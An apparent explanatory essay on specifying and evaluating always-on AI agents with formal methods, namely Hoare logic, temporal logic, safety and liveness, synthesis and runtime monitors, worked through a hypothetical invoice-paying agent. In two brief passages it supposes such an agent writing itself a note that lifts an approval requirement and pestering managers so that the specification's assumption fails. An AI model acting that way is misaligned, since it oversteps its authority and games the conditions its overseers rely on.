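# How to specify and evaluate AI agents that run indefinitely

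## Programs that finish, programs that keep running, and AI agents

A program is correct when it meets its specification, a statement in ordinary words or in logic of what the program should do. The theory of program correctness began with programs that take an input, compute a result and stop. Computer scientists call these transformational systems, and their specifications can state which result belongs to which input. Operating systems and telephone networks are reactive systems, which have no final result. Their purpose is to keep interacting with their surroundings, and their specifications have to cover what they do the whole time they run.

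AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses the actions. Most have been programs that finish. Someone sets a task, and the agent works on it and returns an answer. Companies now also build agents with no planned end, for instance to watch an inbox for years. Such an agent works in an ongoing series of stretches, each of which finishes, so anyone who specifies or tests it needs both the idea of correctness for programs that finish and the one for programs that keep running.

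### Correctness for a program that stops

Xavier Leroy's lecture *How can we reason about software?* (2021) traces the study of this question to Alan Turing's 1949 article on checking a large routine and later articles by Robert Floyd (1967) and Tony Hoare (1969). The standard notation comes from Hoare's article, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which set out axioms and rules of inference for proving properties of programs. The method at first covered only a small class of programs built from while loops, but Hoare soon extended it (Apt and Olderog, 2019).

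A Hoare triple is now usually written {P} C {Q}. C is a program. P, the precondition, is a condition on the program's variables before C starts, and Q, the postcondition, is a condition on them afterwards. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true when it finishes.

A program that adds up the first x odd numbers makes a good example. Pnueli (2007), in *Specifying Biological Systems as Reactive Systems*, specifies it by the requirement that the result y equal x², since 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. One way to write it is:

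```
y := 0
k := 0
while k ≠ x:
    y := y + 2k + 1
    k := k + 1
```

The precondition is "x is an integer" and the postcondition is "y = x²". The proof of the triple uses the equation y = k², which holds before the loop, when both variables are 0. Each pass adds 2k + 1 to y and then 1 to k. Since k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)², the equation still holds after each pass. The loop can only end when k equals x, so if it ends, y = x².

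This proof does not show that the loop ends. If x is −1, k runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on without ever equaling −1, so the program runs forever. The triple is still true because it covers only executions that finish. A program is partially correct if its result is right whenever it stops, and totally correct if it also always stops. The odd-number program is partially correct for every integer x, but total correctness requires the stronger precondition x ≥ 0. Then the distance x − k starts at zero or above and shrinks by one with each pass, so it must reach zero. Hoare's approach proved partial correctness. *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1975) extended it so that a single argument could establish both the right result and termination.

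A program that does nothing but loop forever is partially correct for the postcondition y = x². It is also partially correct for y = 7 and every other postcondition, because partial correctness only requires the postcondition to hold if the program finishes. It isn't totally correct for any of them, unless no input can meet the precondition. This hardly matters for a program that squares numbers, because we can require total correctness.

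### Programs for which stopping is a fault

Neither partial nor total correctness is a useful test for an operating system, which is meant to keep running. Any program that never halts is partially correct, even a useless one, while total correctness requires halting, so a good operating system fails. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), Pnueli complained that the classical approach, in which he included the work of Hoare, Zohar Manna and Susan Owicki, had considered only programs with a distinct beginning and end. It had ignored operating systems and real-time programs, "for which halting is rather an abnormal situation".

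Pnueli's remedy was to state requirements about the whole execution. He modelled a system as a set of states, a starting state and a relation that defines which states may follow which. An execution is then a finite or infinite sequence of states, and a requirement may refer to any point in it. He sorted requirements by how many separate moments they involve. A requirement about a single moment can be that some condition holds in every state the system can reach. Partial correctness is an example, since it requires that whenever the program is at its exit and the input met the precondition, the output meets the postcondition. A requirement about two moments can be that whenever one situation arises, another follows later. Total correctness is of this kind because it requires that whenever the program is at its entry with an acceptable input, it will later be at its exit with the right output.

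So the older definitions are special cases, and operating systems get a definition they never had. Pnueli called it responsiveness, meaning that every request eventually gets a correct response. He did not think these forms covered everything one might want to specify. By his count, saying that a system serves two users in the order they asked involves four moments in time. He left aside the separate question of whether a response comes within ten milliseconds or ten seconds.

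Pnueli used the term "cyclic programs" for programs that run in order to respond continuously to outside stimuli. Nissim Francez wrote his 1976 doctoral thesis on them at the Weizmann Institute. *A proof method for cyclic programs* (Francez and Pnueli, 1978) defined correctness by what a program eventually does instead of by its input and output. Its specifications contained explicit variables for the elapsed time and the program's current location. *An Application of a Method for Analysis of Cyclic Programs* (Francez, 1978) used the method to prove the correctness of a garbage collector by Edsger Dijkstra, which reclaims unused memory while another program keeps working. The explicit time variables made formulas cumbersome. In *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (1982), Owicki and Lamport preferred Pnueli's temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually"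 and needs no time variable.

Owicki and Lamport wrote that termination of an operating system is called "crashing", and that the aim is to prove it does not happen. They divided requirements into safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. Until then, termination was the only liveness property that had received careful formal treatment. They pointed out that a program with several processes can also leave a request unanswered or a message undelivered.

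The word "reactive" came out of an engineering problem. From December 1982, David Harel, a colleague of Pnueli's at the Weizmann Institute, spent his Thursdays advising the team that designed the electronics of an Israeli fighter aircraft. Harel recalls in *Statecharts in the Making* that the radar engineers could give him the exact algorithm for measuring the distance to a target. When he asked what happened if the pilot pressed a certain button, they opened a specification in two volumes of 900 or 1,000 pages each and read out a clause. He then asked whether that was still true with a missile locked on a ground target, and they found a clause in the other volume that said something different. By the eighth or ninth question, even the air force, which had ordered the aircraft, often had no answer, and a programmer would eventually settle the matter while writing a minor procedure.

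On a plane trip some time later, Harel complained that there was no word for systems like this, and Pnueli suggested "reactive". Harel and Pnueli (1985), in *On the Development of Reactive Systems*, identified them as the class for which satisfactory ways of describing behaviour were hardest to find. Harel (1987), in *Statecharts*, contrasted them with transformational systems, for which a relation between inputs and outputs is usually enough. The behaviour of a reactive system is a set of allowed sequences of events, conditions and actions, perhaps with limits on timing. The sequence that one execution produces is called its trace. A reactive specification therefore has to define which traces are acceptable, and that set is usually too large and complicated for a person to take in at once.

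The aircraft contained both kinds of program. The engineers could exactly specify the radar's distance calculation, which takes measurements and returns a number. But the calculation was part of a system that had to respond properly for as long as the aircraft flew, and they could not specify that system as exactly.

### From a language model to an always-on agent

A large language model (LLM) by itself is a transformational program. It takes in text, outputs more text and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by adding tools, a loop and memory. Tools are functions that the model can request in its output, such as a search through a mailbox or a bank transfer. The loop is ordinary code that carries out each request, adds the outcome to the text and calls the model again, until the model produces a final answer instead of another request. Memory is whatever the surrounding software stores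 outside the model and feeds back into the text when it seems relevant. The agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and observations, and it corresponds to the trace.

Developers and researchers usually treat such an agent as something that finishes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual setup, in which the agent receives a task, reasons, calls tools, answers or acts, and then resets. A test or training task with a start, an end and a reset is called an episode. The reset makes the designer's job much easier because nothing from earlier tasks affects the current one. The agent is behaving well if its prompt is clean and it makes only the tool calls it is allowed to make.

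An agent that runs indefinitely uses the same loop with a different system around it. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, explains that "always on" describes only how the product appears to its user. The agent spends most of its time asleep, when it uses no tokens (the units of text by which providers charge for a model). When an event wakes it, the agent starts a session (a transcript of messages and tool calls), carries out the task, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a run, and the cycle repeats without limit.

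In Anthropic's account, the surrounding machinery has five parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Together they determine when the agent wakes, what carries over from one run to the next and how the work reaches the user. An agent of this kind needs an inbox as well as the loop because its events come from many sources, such as scheduled tasks, background jobs and automatic notifications from other software. If each source starts the agent directly, two events that arrive together can set off competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. Anthropic therefore recommends that every source write its events to a durable list, usually a database table, and that a separate worker pick them up from there. The list records each event's status, and the software can remove duplicates.

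Anthropic says these agents have become common again because newer models are better at judging what a user wants and when to check in, and because long tasks have become cheaper. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, solving a task with its Opus 5.5 model cost only 22% of what it had cost with Opus 5. On typical workloads the saving was smaller, at 40%. Anthropic sells these models, and a lower price per solved coding task does not show that an agent can run unattended for a year.

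Ding and colleagues define an always-on agent as one whose behaviour depends on state it accumulated earlier, whether or not it runs every second. A coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks qualifies, even if it acts only when someone types a request. Anthropic's usage is narrower because its agents also act without such a request. The hard cases for specification are agents that start and stop repeatedly with no planned end and also carry stored state from run to run.

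An agent's stored state matters because any part of it can authorise a later action. Ding and colleagues include in this state the agent's memories, open commitments, permissions and credentials, and the conditions that trigger it to act. A saved credential can give access long after the user meant it to lapse. A summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the memory search ranks it higher. Checking the current prompt fixes neither problem, because the fault is in the stored state.

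They also list conditions that an agent should preserve when it handles its state. For example, deleting a record should also delete whatever the agent derived from it. An agent that resets after every task meets such conditions automatically, much as an endless loop meets every postcondition. Good performance on separate episodes is therefore no evidence that an agent will meet them once it keeps its state. In the survey's classification, more research addresses accumulating and retrieving state than governing it or undoing its effects, though the classification is meant as an overview of the field and not a complete count.

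### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small firm sets up an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads each invoice that arrives by email and pays it if a manager has approved it. Otherwise it disputes the invoice with the supplier or escalates it to a person at the firm. It sends the owner a weekly report and stops if the owner orders it to. The agent starts running when an email arrives, when a timer for the weekly report goes off, or when the owner sends a message. Between runs it keeps a ledger of paid invoices, a list of open disputes, notes about suppliers and the credential for the firm's bank account.

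A single run of this agent is a transformational program. It takes an event and the stored state and returns actions and a new stored state, so a Hoare triple suits it well. The precondition might be that the event is an invoice the agent has not yet dealt with, that the ledger lists exactly the invoices already paid, and that no stop order is in force. The postcondition might be that the agent has paid the invoice once, in the right amount and to the right account, if it was approved, and has disputed or escalated it if not; that it has paid nothing else; and that the ledger is again accurate. Partial correctness means that if the run ends, the postcondition holds. The firm will want total correctness, which also requires the run to end, because a run that calls tools forever can hold up every invoice behind it.

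The ledger's accuracy appears in both the precondition and the postcondition because each run starts from the state the previous run left and depends on that state being correct. Suppose the agent pays an approved invoice correctly, then saves a note that this supplier's invoices no longer need approval. That run would satisfy a postcondition that mentions only payments. Three months later, another run reads the note and pays an invoice that nobody approved. If the precondition requires accurate notes, this later run doesn't violate its triple either, because a triple guarantees nothing when its precondition is false. The specification can catch the fault only if it covers what a run may write into the store.

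Some failures occur even though every run is correct. If the mail system drops an invoice, no event reaches the inbox, so no run begins and the supplier goes unpaid. The supplier also goes unpaid if the agent escalates an invoice to a manager who never replies, and nothing wakes the agent to ask again. The run that escalated the invoice still satisfied its postcondition. Both cases violate a requirement on the whole sequence of runs, that the firm settles every invoice it receives, one way or another. Pnueli called this kind of requirement responsiveness.

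The whole sequence of runs is a reactive system, and its ending would usually be a crash in Owicki and Lamport's sense, unless the owner had given the stop order. The firm wants the agent to continue until that order and make no payments afterward, even if approved invoices are waiting in the inbox. No triple about handling one invoice can express this requirement, because the requirement concerns the order of events across runs.

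The definitions of the 1970s and 1980s thus fit the invoice agent fairly well. Pnueli required only that a system change in discrete steps, and he allowed several possible next states, which suits a model that may answer the same email differently at different times. Proofs are harder to apply. The proof about odd numbers worked because the five lines of code show exactly what each pass does to y and k. An engineer can still reason this way about the ledger, the inbox and the code that sends payments. But nobody can tell from a language model's weights which tool it will request next, so evidence about that part of the agent has to come mainly from watching what it does.

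## Stating requirements on behaviour that has no end

The firm with the invoice agent can state exactly which behaviour it would accept, even without a proof about its language model. To do so, it needs to define what a requirement on a whole trace is, and it needs a notation that keeps such requirements short.

### Properties and temporal logic

Here, a trace is an infinite sequence of states s0, s1, s2 and so on. If an execution stops, its last state repeats forever, so finite executions fit the same definition. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as any set of such traces. A program has the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set. If the program can produce even one trace outside the set, it lacks the property, however rarely that trace occurs. People who test language models often have to settle for a requirement that holds with some probability.

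These sets are usually infinite, so nobody can list their members. Pnueli's temporal logic describes them with formulas instead. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula combines statements about single states with operators that refer to later states:

```
X p      next: p is true at the next step
G p      always: p is true now and at every later step
F p      eventually: p is true now or at some later step
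p U q    until: q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that
p W q    weak until: either p U q, or p is true forever
```

More exactly, p U q is true at position i of a trace if q is true at some position j ≥ i and p is true at every position from i up to, but not including, j. Weak until drops the requirement that q ever become true. The signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then) have their usual meanings.

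*Verification of Concurrent Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1981) uses weather to introduce temporal logic. If each state is a day, rain → F ¬rain means that if it rains today, a dry day will come. G(rain → F ¬rain) means that this holds every day, so no rain lasts forever. The operators can also be combined directly. GF p means that p is true infinitely often, and FG p means that p is always true from some point on.

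### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider turned Owicki and Lamport's informal distinction between safety and liveness into exact definitions. In these, P is a property, and a beginning is any finite sequence of states:

```
P is a safety property if:
    every trace outside P has a beginning
    that no continuation can turn into a trace in P

P is a liveness property if:
    every beginning has some continuation
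    that turns it into a trace in P
```

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be repaired. A liveness property can always still be satisfied later, however long the agent has run without satisfying it. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, because missing the deadline is a bad event at a definite moment.

In *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, Manolios and Trefler (2003) classify some example properties of sequences of symbols. "The first symbol is a" is a safety property, and "a occurs infinitely often" is a liveness property. "The first symbol is a, and some later symbol is not" is neither, because it combines a safety property with a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is such a combination.

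Their proof used topology, but the argument needs only the definitions. For any property P, let C be the set of traces whose every beginning has some continuation in P. C is a safety property, because a trace outside C has a beginning with no continuation in P, and every other trace with that beginning is outside C too. Now let L contain all the traces in P and all the traces outside C. L is a liveness property, because every beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside C and therefore in L. P is exactly the overlap of C and L, because both contain P and every other member of L is outside C.

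For example, ¬pay U approve means that approval eventually comes and no payment happens before it. It splits into the safety property ¬pay W approve and the liveness property F approve.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that if a system has at least two possible states, a and b, every property P is the overlap of two liveness properties. One is P plus every trace that ends in a forever, and the other is P plus every trace that ends in b forever. Their overlap is P because no trace ends both ways. Gordon Plotkin, who had suggested the topological approach, disliked the definition because the overlap of two liveness properties may not be a liveness property. A specification can therefore consist entirely of liveness requirements and still forbid something definite. It can even be impossible to meet. For example, FG off and GF on are both liveness properties, but no switch can satisfy both.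 Checking a specification's clauses one by one is therefore not enough.

Total correctness combines partial correctness, a safety property, with termination, a liveness property. For the odd-number program, the proof of partial correctness needed an invariant (y = k²), and the proof of termination needed a decreasing measure (x − k).

Pnueli stated both arguments for systems in general. One proves that p always holds by showing that it holds in the starting state and that every possible step preserves it. Often one has to prove something stronger than p, because knowing only that p holds now isn't enough to show that it holds after the next step. One proves that q eventually follows p by finding a whole number that every step lowers until q happens. Since the number can't fall forever, q must happen. Manolios and Trefler note that automatic methods for safety properties often do not work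 for liveness. For some systems with infinitely many states, a program can determine whether a safety violation is possible, but no program can determine whether a fair execution exists, meaning one in which every part of the system gets its turn.

### The invoice agent's specification

Suppose each step of the agent's trace contains one event. For an invoice i, the events are its arrival (receive_i), a manager's approval (approve_i), and the agent's payment, dispute or escalation (pay_i, dispute_i, escalate_i). The agent can also send its weekly report, and the owner can order it to stop or resume. Let act stand for any payment, dispute, escalation or report. The firm's main requirements are then:

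| Clause | Formula, for every invoice i | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | ¬pay_i W approve_i | safety |
| Single payment | G (pay_i → X G ¬pay_i) | safety |
| Settlement | G (receive_i → F (pay_i ∨ dispute_i ∨ escalate_i)) | liveness |
| Reports | GF report | liveness |
| Stop | G (stop → (¬act W resume)) | safety |

The Approval clause uses weak until because a manager may never approve the invoice, in which case the agent must never pay it. Manna and Pnueli (1983), in *Proving Precedence Properties*, call this kind of requirement "absence of unsolicited response" and say that people often overlook it. Their example is a program that must not hand a shared resource to a process that never asked for it.

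An agent that does nothing meets every safety clause, because it never pays without approval, pays twice or acts after a stop order. In the same way, an endless loop is partially correct for every postcondition. A firm that checks only for forbidden actions will therefore give its best score to an agent that has crashed. An inactive agent does fail the Reports clause, and it fails the Settlement clause once an invoice arrives.

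The liveness clauses have a loophole too. An agent that escalates every invoice, sends its reports and obeys stop orders satisfies every clause in the table without paying anyone. To close the loophole, the firm could add F approve_i → F pay_i, which requires the agent to pay any invoice that a manager ever approves. The more natural-looking formula G (approve_i → F pay_i) would require a second payment if a manager clicked "approve" again after the first, and the Single payment clause forbids that.

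The Settlement clause also counts an escalation as an answer, even if the manager never replies. Adding the clause G (escalate_i → X F (decide_i ∨ escalate_i)), where decide_i is the manager's decision, would require the agent to keep asking until the manager decides.

The formulas are exact only about events that somebody has already classified. They don't determine whether "fine by me, go ahead" in an email is an approval of invoice 417, or whether two attachments are the same invoice. When the system includes a language model, much of the difficulty is in classifying these events.

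### From correct runs to a correct system

The firm can test and specify single runs much more easily than an endless sequence of them. The guarantee for a single run carries over to the whole sequence if four conditions hold:

- At the start, the store satisfies an invariant I. For this agent, I means that the ledger lists exactly the paid invoices and that the records of approvals are accurate.
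- Any run that starts with I true comes to an end, answers the event that woke it, and leaves I true.
- Runs happen one at a time, and between runs nothing else changes the store or pays an invoice.
- The inbox keeps every event until a run takes it, a new run starts whenever events are waiting and no run is under way, and no event waits forever while runs take others.

I is then true between runs, by induction, because it is true before the first run and each run that starts with I true ends with I true. I may be false during a run, for instance after the bank has made a payment but before the agent has entered it in the ledger.

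Every event also gets an answer if the inbox is a queue. Suppose an event has n others ahead of it. Each run takes one event from the front and ends, while new events join at the back, so n falls by one with each run. When n reaches zero, the next run takes the event and answers it. If the inbox served urgent events first, n might never reach zero, because new urgent invoices could keep joining ahead of an ordinary one.

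Most of the clauses in the table follow from these conclusions. The Settlement clause follows if an answer to an invoice is a payment, dispute or escalation. The Reports clause follows if a timer keeps adding report events to the inbox. The Approval and Single payment clauses follow if each run makes at most one payment, and only for an invoice recorded as approved and unpaid.

An engineer can ensure that every run of a language model ends by limiting the number of tool calls. This may look like the hardest of the four conditions to establish, since nobody has a measure that otherwise falls with each call. The limit supplies one, the number of calls remaining, and the surrounding code ends the run when it reaches zero. To meet the rest of the condition, that code also has to escalate the unfinished invoice and leave the ledger accurate.

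The Stop clause does not follow, because an agent that queues a stop order behind 40 invoices will answer it only after dealing with them all. Even if the order goes to the front of the queue, it may arrive during a run whose precondition was true at the start. That run can pay an invoice after the stop order and still satisfy its triple. To meet the clause, the code that sends payments has to check for a stop order immediately before each payment, with no gap between the two in which an order could arrive.

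The condition that runs happen one at a time is easy to break by accident. Suppose a supplier emails invoice 417 and then attaches it again to a reminder. The manager has approved it, and the inbox holds two events. To save time, the firm has set up two workers, which start run A and run B together:

```
run A looks up invoice 417 in the ledger and does not find it
run B looks up invoice 417 in the ledger and does not find it
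run A pays invoice 417
run A enters the payment in the ledger
run B pays invoice 417
run B finds the entry already there and ends
```

The firm has paid twice, but its ledger shows one payment. Run B relied on a stale answer from the ledger. Either run would have satisfied its triple if it had run alone, and the ledger was accurate when both began. But a triple describes a program whose variables no other program can change. As Manna and Pnueli observed, the input-output relations of two processes don't determine what they will do in parallel, because each may interfere with the other.

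Pnueli's 1977 article gives a small example of the same fault. A programmer may treat y := f(y) as one indivisible step. If another process can change y in the middle, the programmer should write it as two steps, t := y and then y := f(t), to show the possible interference. Owicki and Lamport likewise require anyone who specifies a concurrent program to declare which actions are indivisible. For the invoice agent, checking the ledger and paying would have to be one indivisible action, but they usually aren't because the ledger and the bank are separate systems.

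The double payment can also happen when runs don't overlap. If the machine crashes after run A pays but before it records the payment, the ledger doesn't show the payment and a later run pays again. Recording the payment first prevents this safety violation but risks a liveness violation, because a crash between the two steps leaves an unpaid invoice that the ledger lists as paid. A better remedy is to send the bank the invoice number with each payment and have the bank refuse any number it has already processed, so that the check happens in the same place as the payment.

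### Correctness as keeping promises

In the late 1980s, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, took another approach to programs of this kind. He proposed Elephant 2000, a language for programs that deal with people and with other organisations' software. Their inputs and outputs would be speech acts, such as questions, answers, offers and promises. Part of a program's correctness would then be performing these acts properly, by giving true answers and keeping its promises.

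This suits an agent that writes its own emails. If the invoice agent tells a supplier "we will pay you once the goods arrive", it takes on an obligation that isn't in the firm's table. A general clause can cover it: for every action x, G (promise_x → F x). Each new promise then adds an obligation without changing the formula.

McCarthy also wanted programs to refer directly to the past. In his example, an airline passenger has a reservation if he has made one and not cancelled it. Similarly, "already paid" would mean that a payment has occurred, not that a ledger contains an entry. The specification then doesn't depend on a ledger that may be out of date, though whoever implements the language still has to keep an up-to-date record.

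He distinguished a program's inputs and outputs from what it accomplishes in the world. An agent can send the right instruction to a bank without the supplier ever receiving the money, so a proof that the supplier gets paid needs assumptions about the bank.

### Assumptions about the surroundings

A specification states its assumptions in a formula A → B, where A describes the system's surroundings and B describes what the system guarantees if A holds. In an early example from Manna and Pnueli's 1983 report, a process that requests a shared resource must not withdraw its request before it receives the resource. They make this requirement part of the specification's precondition. Without it, they argue, nobody could build a reasonable allocator, because the allocator would have to respond to requests that appear and disappear.

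The invoice firm might assume that its mail server delivers every message and that its bank eventually accepts a valid payment. It should keep the safety clauses outside the implication, since an outage at the bank does not justify paying twice. It should also avoid assumptions that the agent can influence. If every guarantee depended on managers eventually answering their messages, an agent could pester them until they blocked it. The assumption would then be false, and the formula A → B would be true whatever the agent did afterwards.

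Fairness is an assumption about which of several possible steps happens next. Manna and Pnueli define a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker, which they call justice, requires that a step eventually happen if it is always possible from some point on. The stronger, which they call fairness, requires that a step happen infinitely often if it becomes possible infinitely often, even if it keeps becoming impossible in between. If a bank's payment service goes down every few minutes, forever, justice alone allows the agent to try only during outages and never pay anyone, while under fairness a payment eventually gets through.

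Owicki and Lamport point out that a safety property that holds under fair scheduling also holds under unfair scheduling, because any violation would occur within a finite stretch of the unfair execution, and a fair execution could begin with that same stretch. Liveness properties often do need fairness, but fairness does not limit how long a request may wait. Manna and Pnueli offer a middle course between unlimited waiting and strict first-come, first-served order by letting a later request overtake an earlier one at most a fixed number of times.

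### Specifications that no program can meet

Even a consistent specification can be impossible to implement. In *Synthesis of Designs*, Pnueli (2006) distinguishes specifications that contradict themselves from those that would require clairvoyance. "Pay a deposit today if and only if the supplier will deliver next month" would require clairvoyance. Many traces satisfy it, but no agent can ensure it, because the agent has to decide before the supplier does. A specification is realizable if some system can satisfy it whatever inputs arrive. Pnueli credits Roni Rosner with insisting, in 1988, that these include inputs from an adversary.

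The table for the invoice agent is satisfiable but not realizable. If the owner orders a stop and never says "resume", the Stop clause forbids all further reports while the Reports clause requires infinitely many. The firm can fix this by making the Settlement and Reports clauses depend on the assumption G (stop → F resume). The firm also needs the stronger kind of fairness, because otherwise an owner who alternated between "stop" and "resume" could interrupt the agent every time before it acted.

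Finding such clashes automatically, and building a system when there are none, is an old problem. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) traces it to Alonzo Church, who asked in 1963 for a method that turns a logical formula into a circuit whose every infinite behaviour satisfies it. Michael Rabin, and separately Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber, solved the problem in 1969. Pnueli and Rosner studied it for LTL in 1989. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition* (2016) describes the modern task as deciding whether any finite-state machine can read the inputs and produce outputs that satisfy the formula in every possible execution, and constructing such a machine if one exists.

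Pnueli and Rosner proved that this task is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Increasing n from 5 to 6, for example, raises 2 to the power 2ⁿ from about 4 billion to about 18 billion billion. Pnueli traces the two exponentials to two steps in the method. The first translates the formula into an automaton that may have several possible next states for the same input, which can take exponentially many states. The second converts that automaton into one with a single next state for each input, which can increase the number of states exponentially again. The result applies to formulas about a fixed, finite set of events, so it does not cover a requirement on "every invoice i" when the number of invoices has no limit.

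Researchers have since found methods that need less computation for restricted kinds of formula, and a regular competition compares their tools. *Reactive Synthesis* gives a different reason why few engineers use these tools, which is that specifications, especially complete ones, are hard to write. The invoice table shows this difficulty. An agent could satisfy its five short clauses by escalating everything, and an owner who never said "resume" could make them impossible to satisfy. Synthesis also could not produce the part of the agent that understands email, but it might produce the small program between the model and the bank that decides whether a payment may go through.

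### Does interaction go beyond algorithms?

In 1997, Peter Wegner argued that the classical theory of computation does not cover interactive systems. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, starts with its whole input on a tape and accepts no more while it runs. Wegner claimed that machines that take input as they run can do things no algorithm can. He also wrote that proving such systems correct is "not merely hard but impossible" (quoted in Ammon, 2009, *Beyond Turing Machines*). His reason was that their inputs are infinite sequences, and no procedure can list all the infinite sequences over even a small alphabet.

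Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, defended the thesis that Turing machines can compute everything an algorithm can. According to Ammon, they concluded that interaction machines cannot compute any function that Turing machines cannot. Ammon sided with Wegner. He argued that a system open to its environment can keep changing its own description, so no machine specified in advance captures it, but he did not regard this as refuting Church's thesis.

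Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, answered with two constructions. The first records every keystroke that a computer receives during its working life and feeds the recording to an identical computer. The second computer has all its input on a tape, and it goes through the same states and produces the same outputs as the first. The other construction takes a Turing machine with separate tapes for input, output and working notes, and replaces every instruction to halt with an instruction to return to the starting state. The machine then handles one input after another and keeps its notes from each. It is still a Turing machine, and it has the same structure as an always-on agent, with the notes as the agent's stored state.

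Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, compared Wegner's position to the complaint that Turing machines cannot toast bread, when a Turing machine connected to a toaster can run it. He also said that theorists had modelled interaction whenever they needed to, such as when studying cryptographic protocols. In the comments, the computer scientist Vijay D'Silva agreed that Turing machines can simulate every interactive formalism but called them an inconvenient tool for studying interaction, because the encoding hides what is interesting. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope* similarly observes that formalisms that can compute the same functions may still differ in what they can conveniently express.

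The replies seem right about what machines can compute. Wegner's claim about proofs also fails, at least as a general statement. A proof by invariant covers every possible input stream without listing any of them, just as the proof about odd numbers covered infinitely many integers. Manna and Pnueli showed in 1983 that, for programs with finitely many states, an algorithm can decide whether the main classes of temporal property hold. Wegner had a stronger case that an input-output function is the wrong way to describe an interactive system, but temporal logic had been an answer to that problem for twenty years.

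Cockshott and Michaelson's recording reproduces a computer's behaviour only if the second machine is identical to the first. If a language model chooses its words partly at random, the recording would also have to include those random choices. If a firm replays last year's inbox to a new version of its agent, the new agent may ask a supplier a question that the old one never asked, and the recording will contain no reply.

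## What can be decided from a finite record of behaviour

The requirements on the invoice agent concern infinite traces, but every test and log is finite, so the firm has to judge the agent by the beginning of a trace. This is sometimes enough. If the log shows that the agent paid an invoice no manager had approved, the agent has breached the Approval clause, and nothing it does later can change that. But no log, however long, is enough to decide whether the agent meets the Settlement clause, which requires an answer to every invoice.

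### Three verdicts on an unfinished trace

Computer scientists call a finite beginning of a trace a prefix. In 2001, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi defined two kinds of prefix that settle a question early. A bad prefix for a property has no continuation with the property, and a good prefix has no continuation without it. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, used them to define three verdicts on an LTL formula:

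```
satisfied    every infinite continuation of the log satisfies the formula
violated     no infinite continuation of the log satisfies the formula
undecided    some continuations satisfy the formula and others do not
```

A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows and outputs one of these verdicts after each step. It examines only the current execution and needs no model of the system that produces it, so engineers can use one on an agent even if nobody can analyse its language model.

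The Approval clause can produce all three verdicts. For invoice 417, the verdict is "undecided" while the invoice waits. It permanently becomes "satisfied" once a manager approves the invoice, or "violated" if the agent pays first. With only two verdicts, the monitor would have to output "true" or "false" during the wait. If it output "true", an invoice still waiting for approval would get the same verdict as an approved one.

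To build a monitor, Bauer and colleagues translate the formula and its negation into two automata. After each event, the monitor computes which states each automaton could be in and checks whether any of them still has an acceptable continuation. If the formula's automaton has none left, the verdict is "violated". If the negation's automaton has none left, the verdict is "satisfied". The monitor therefore gives a verdict as soon as one is justified. In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but on 54 formulas from real specifications, the number of states was in the same range as the formula's length.

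A specification as a whole can be decided even when each of its clauses is undecided. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives the example F a ∨ F ¬a, which is certain to hold before anything has happened, although each half is undecided. Monitoring clauses separately can therefore hide a violation. A monitor for the contradictory pair FG off and GF on outputs "violated" on an empty log, while separate monitors for the two clauses output "undecided" forever.

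### Why no log can settle "every request is answered"

Amjad and colleagues also give a short proof that no monitor for the formula G (request → F acknowledge) is of any use. Any finite log can be continued with acknowledgements forever, which satisfies the formula, or with requests forever and no acknowledgement, which violates it. The verdict is therefore always "undecided".

The Settlement clause has the same form. Even if a year's log shows that the agent answered every invoice within a day, the agent may never answer the next one. Even if the log shows 300 ignored invoices, the agent may still answer them all tomorrow. For a single invoice that arrives only once, such as invoice 417, a record of payment confirms that the agent answered it, but no log can show that the agent never will. If new invoices can always arrive, a log can't confirm that the agent will answer them all, either.

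The Reports clause, GF report, fails in a similar way. The firm can confirm from a log that the agent has sent at least one report, at least 50, or at least any other given number. But GF report requires the agent to reach every such number, and no finite log can confirm that.

A log showing that an agent has sent the same query to a dead server 400 times does not prove that the agent is stuck. A return to an earlier state does show that a program with finitely many states can repeat the same loop forever. Bauer and colleagues warn against using this argument on a running system, because the log usually contains a few variables of interest and not the system's complete state. The agent may have a retry counter that the log omits, or the model may happen to choose a different action on the 401st attempt.

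Requirements that no finite record can confirm or refute are common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a survey of real specifications. For 43 of them (44 in another passage of the article), the monitor had a single state and could only output "undecided".

Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks (2006) called a property monitorable after a given log if some finite continuation of that log would produce a definite verdict. Later authors disagree about how to define monitorability without reference to a particular log. Bauer and colleagues call a property monitorable if every log has such a continuation, and they call a log that has none an "ugly" prefix. A weaker definition requires only that at least one log produce a verdict. Amjad and colleagues report that people often attribute this definition to Pnueli and Zaks. The formula X b ∨ GF a meets only the weaker definition. If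 b is true at the second step, the formula is satisfied. Otherwise, it is satisfied only if a is true infinitely often, which no finite log can establish or rule out, so further monitoring cannot produce a verdict.

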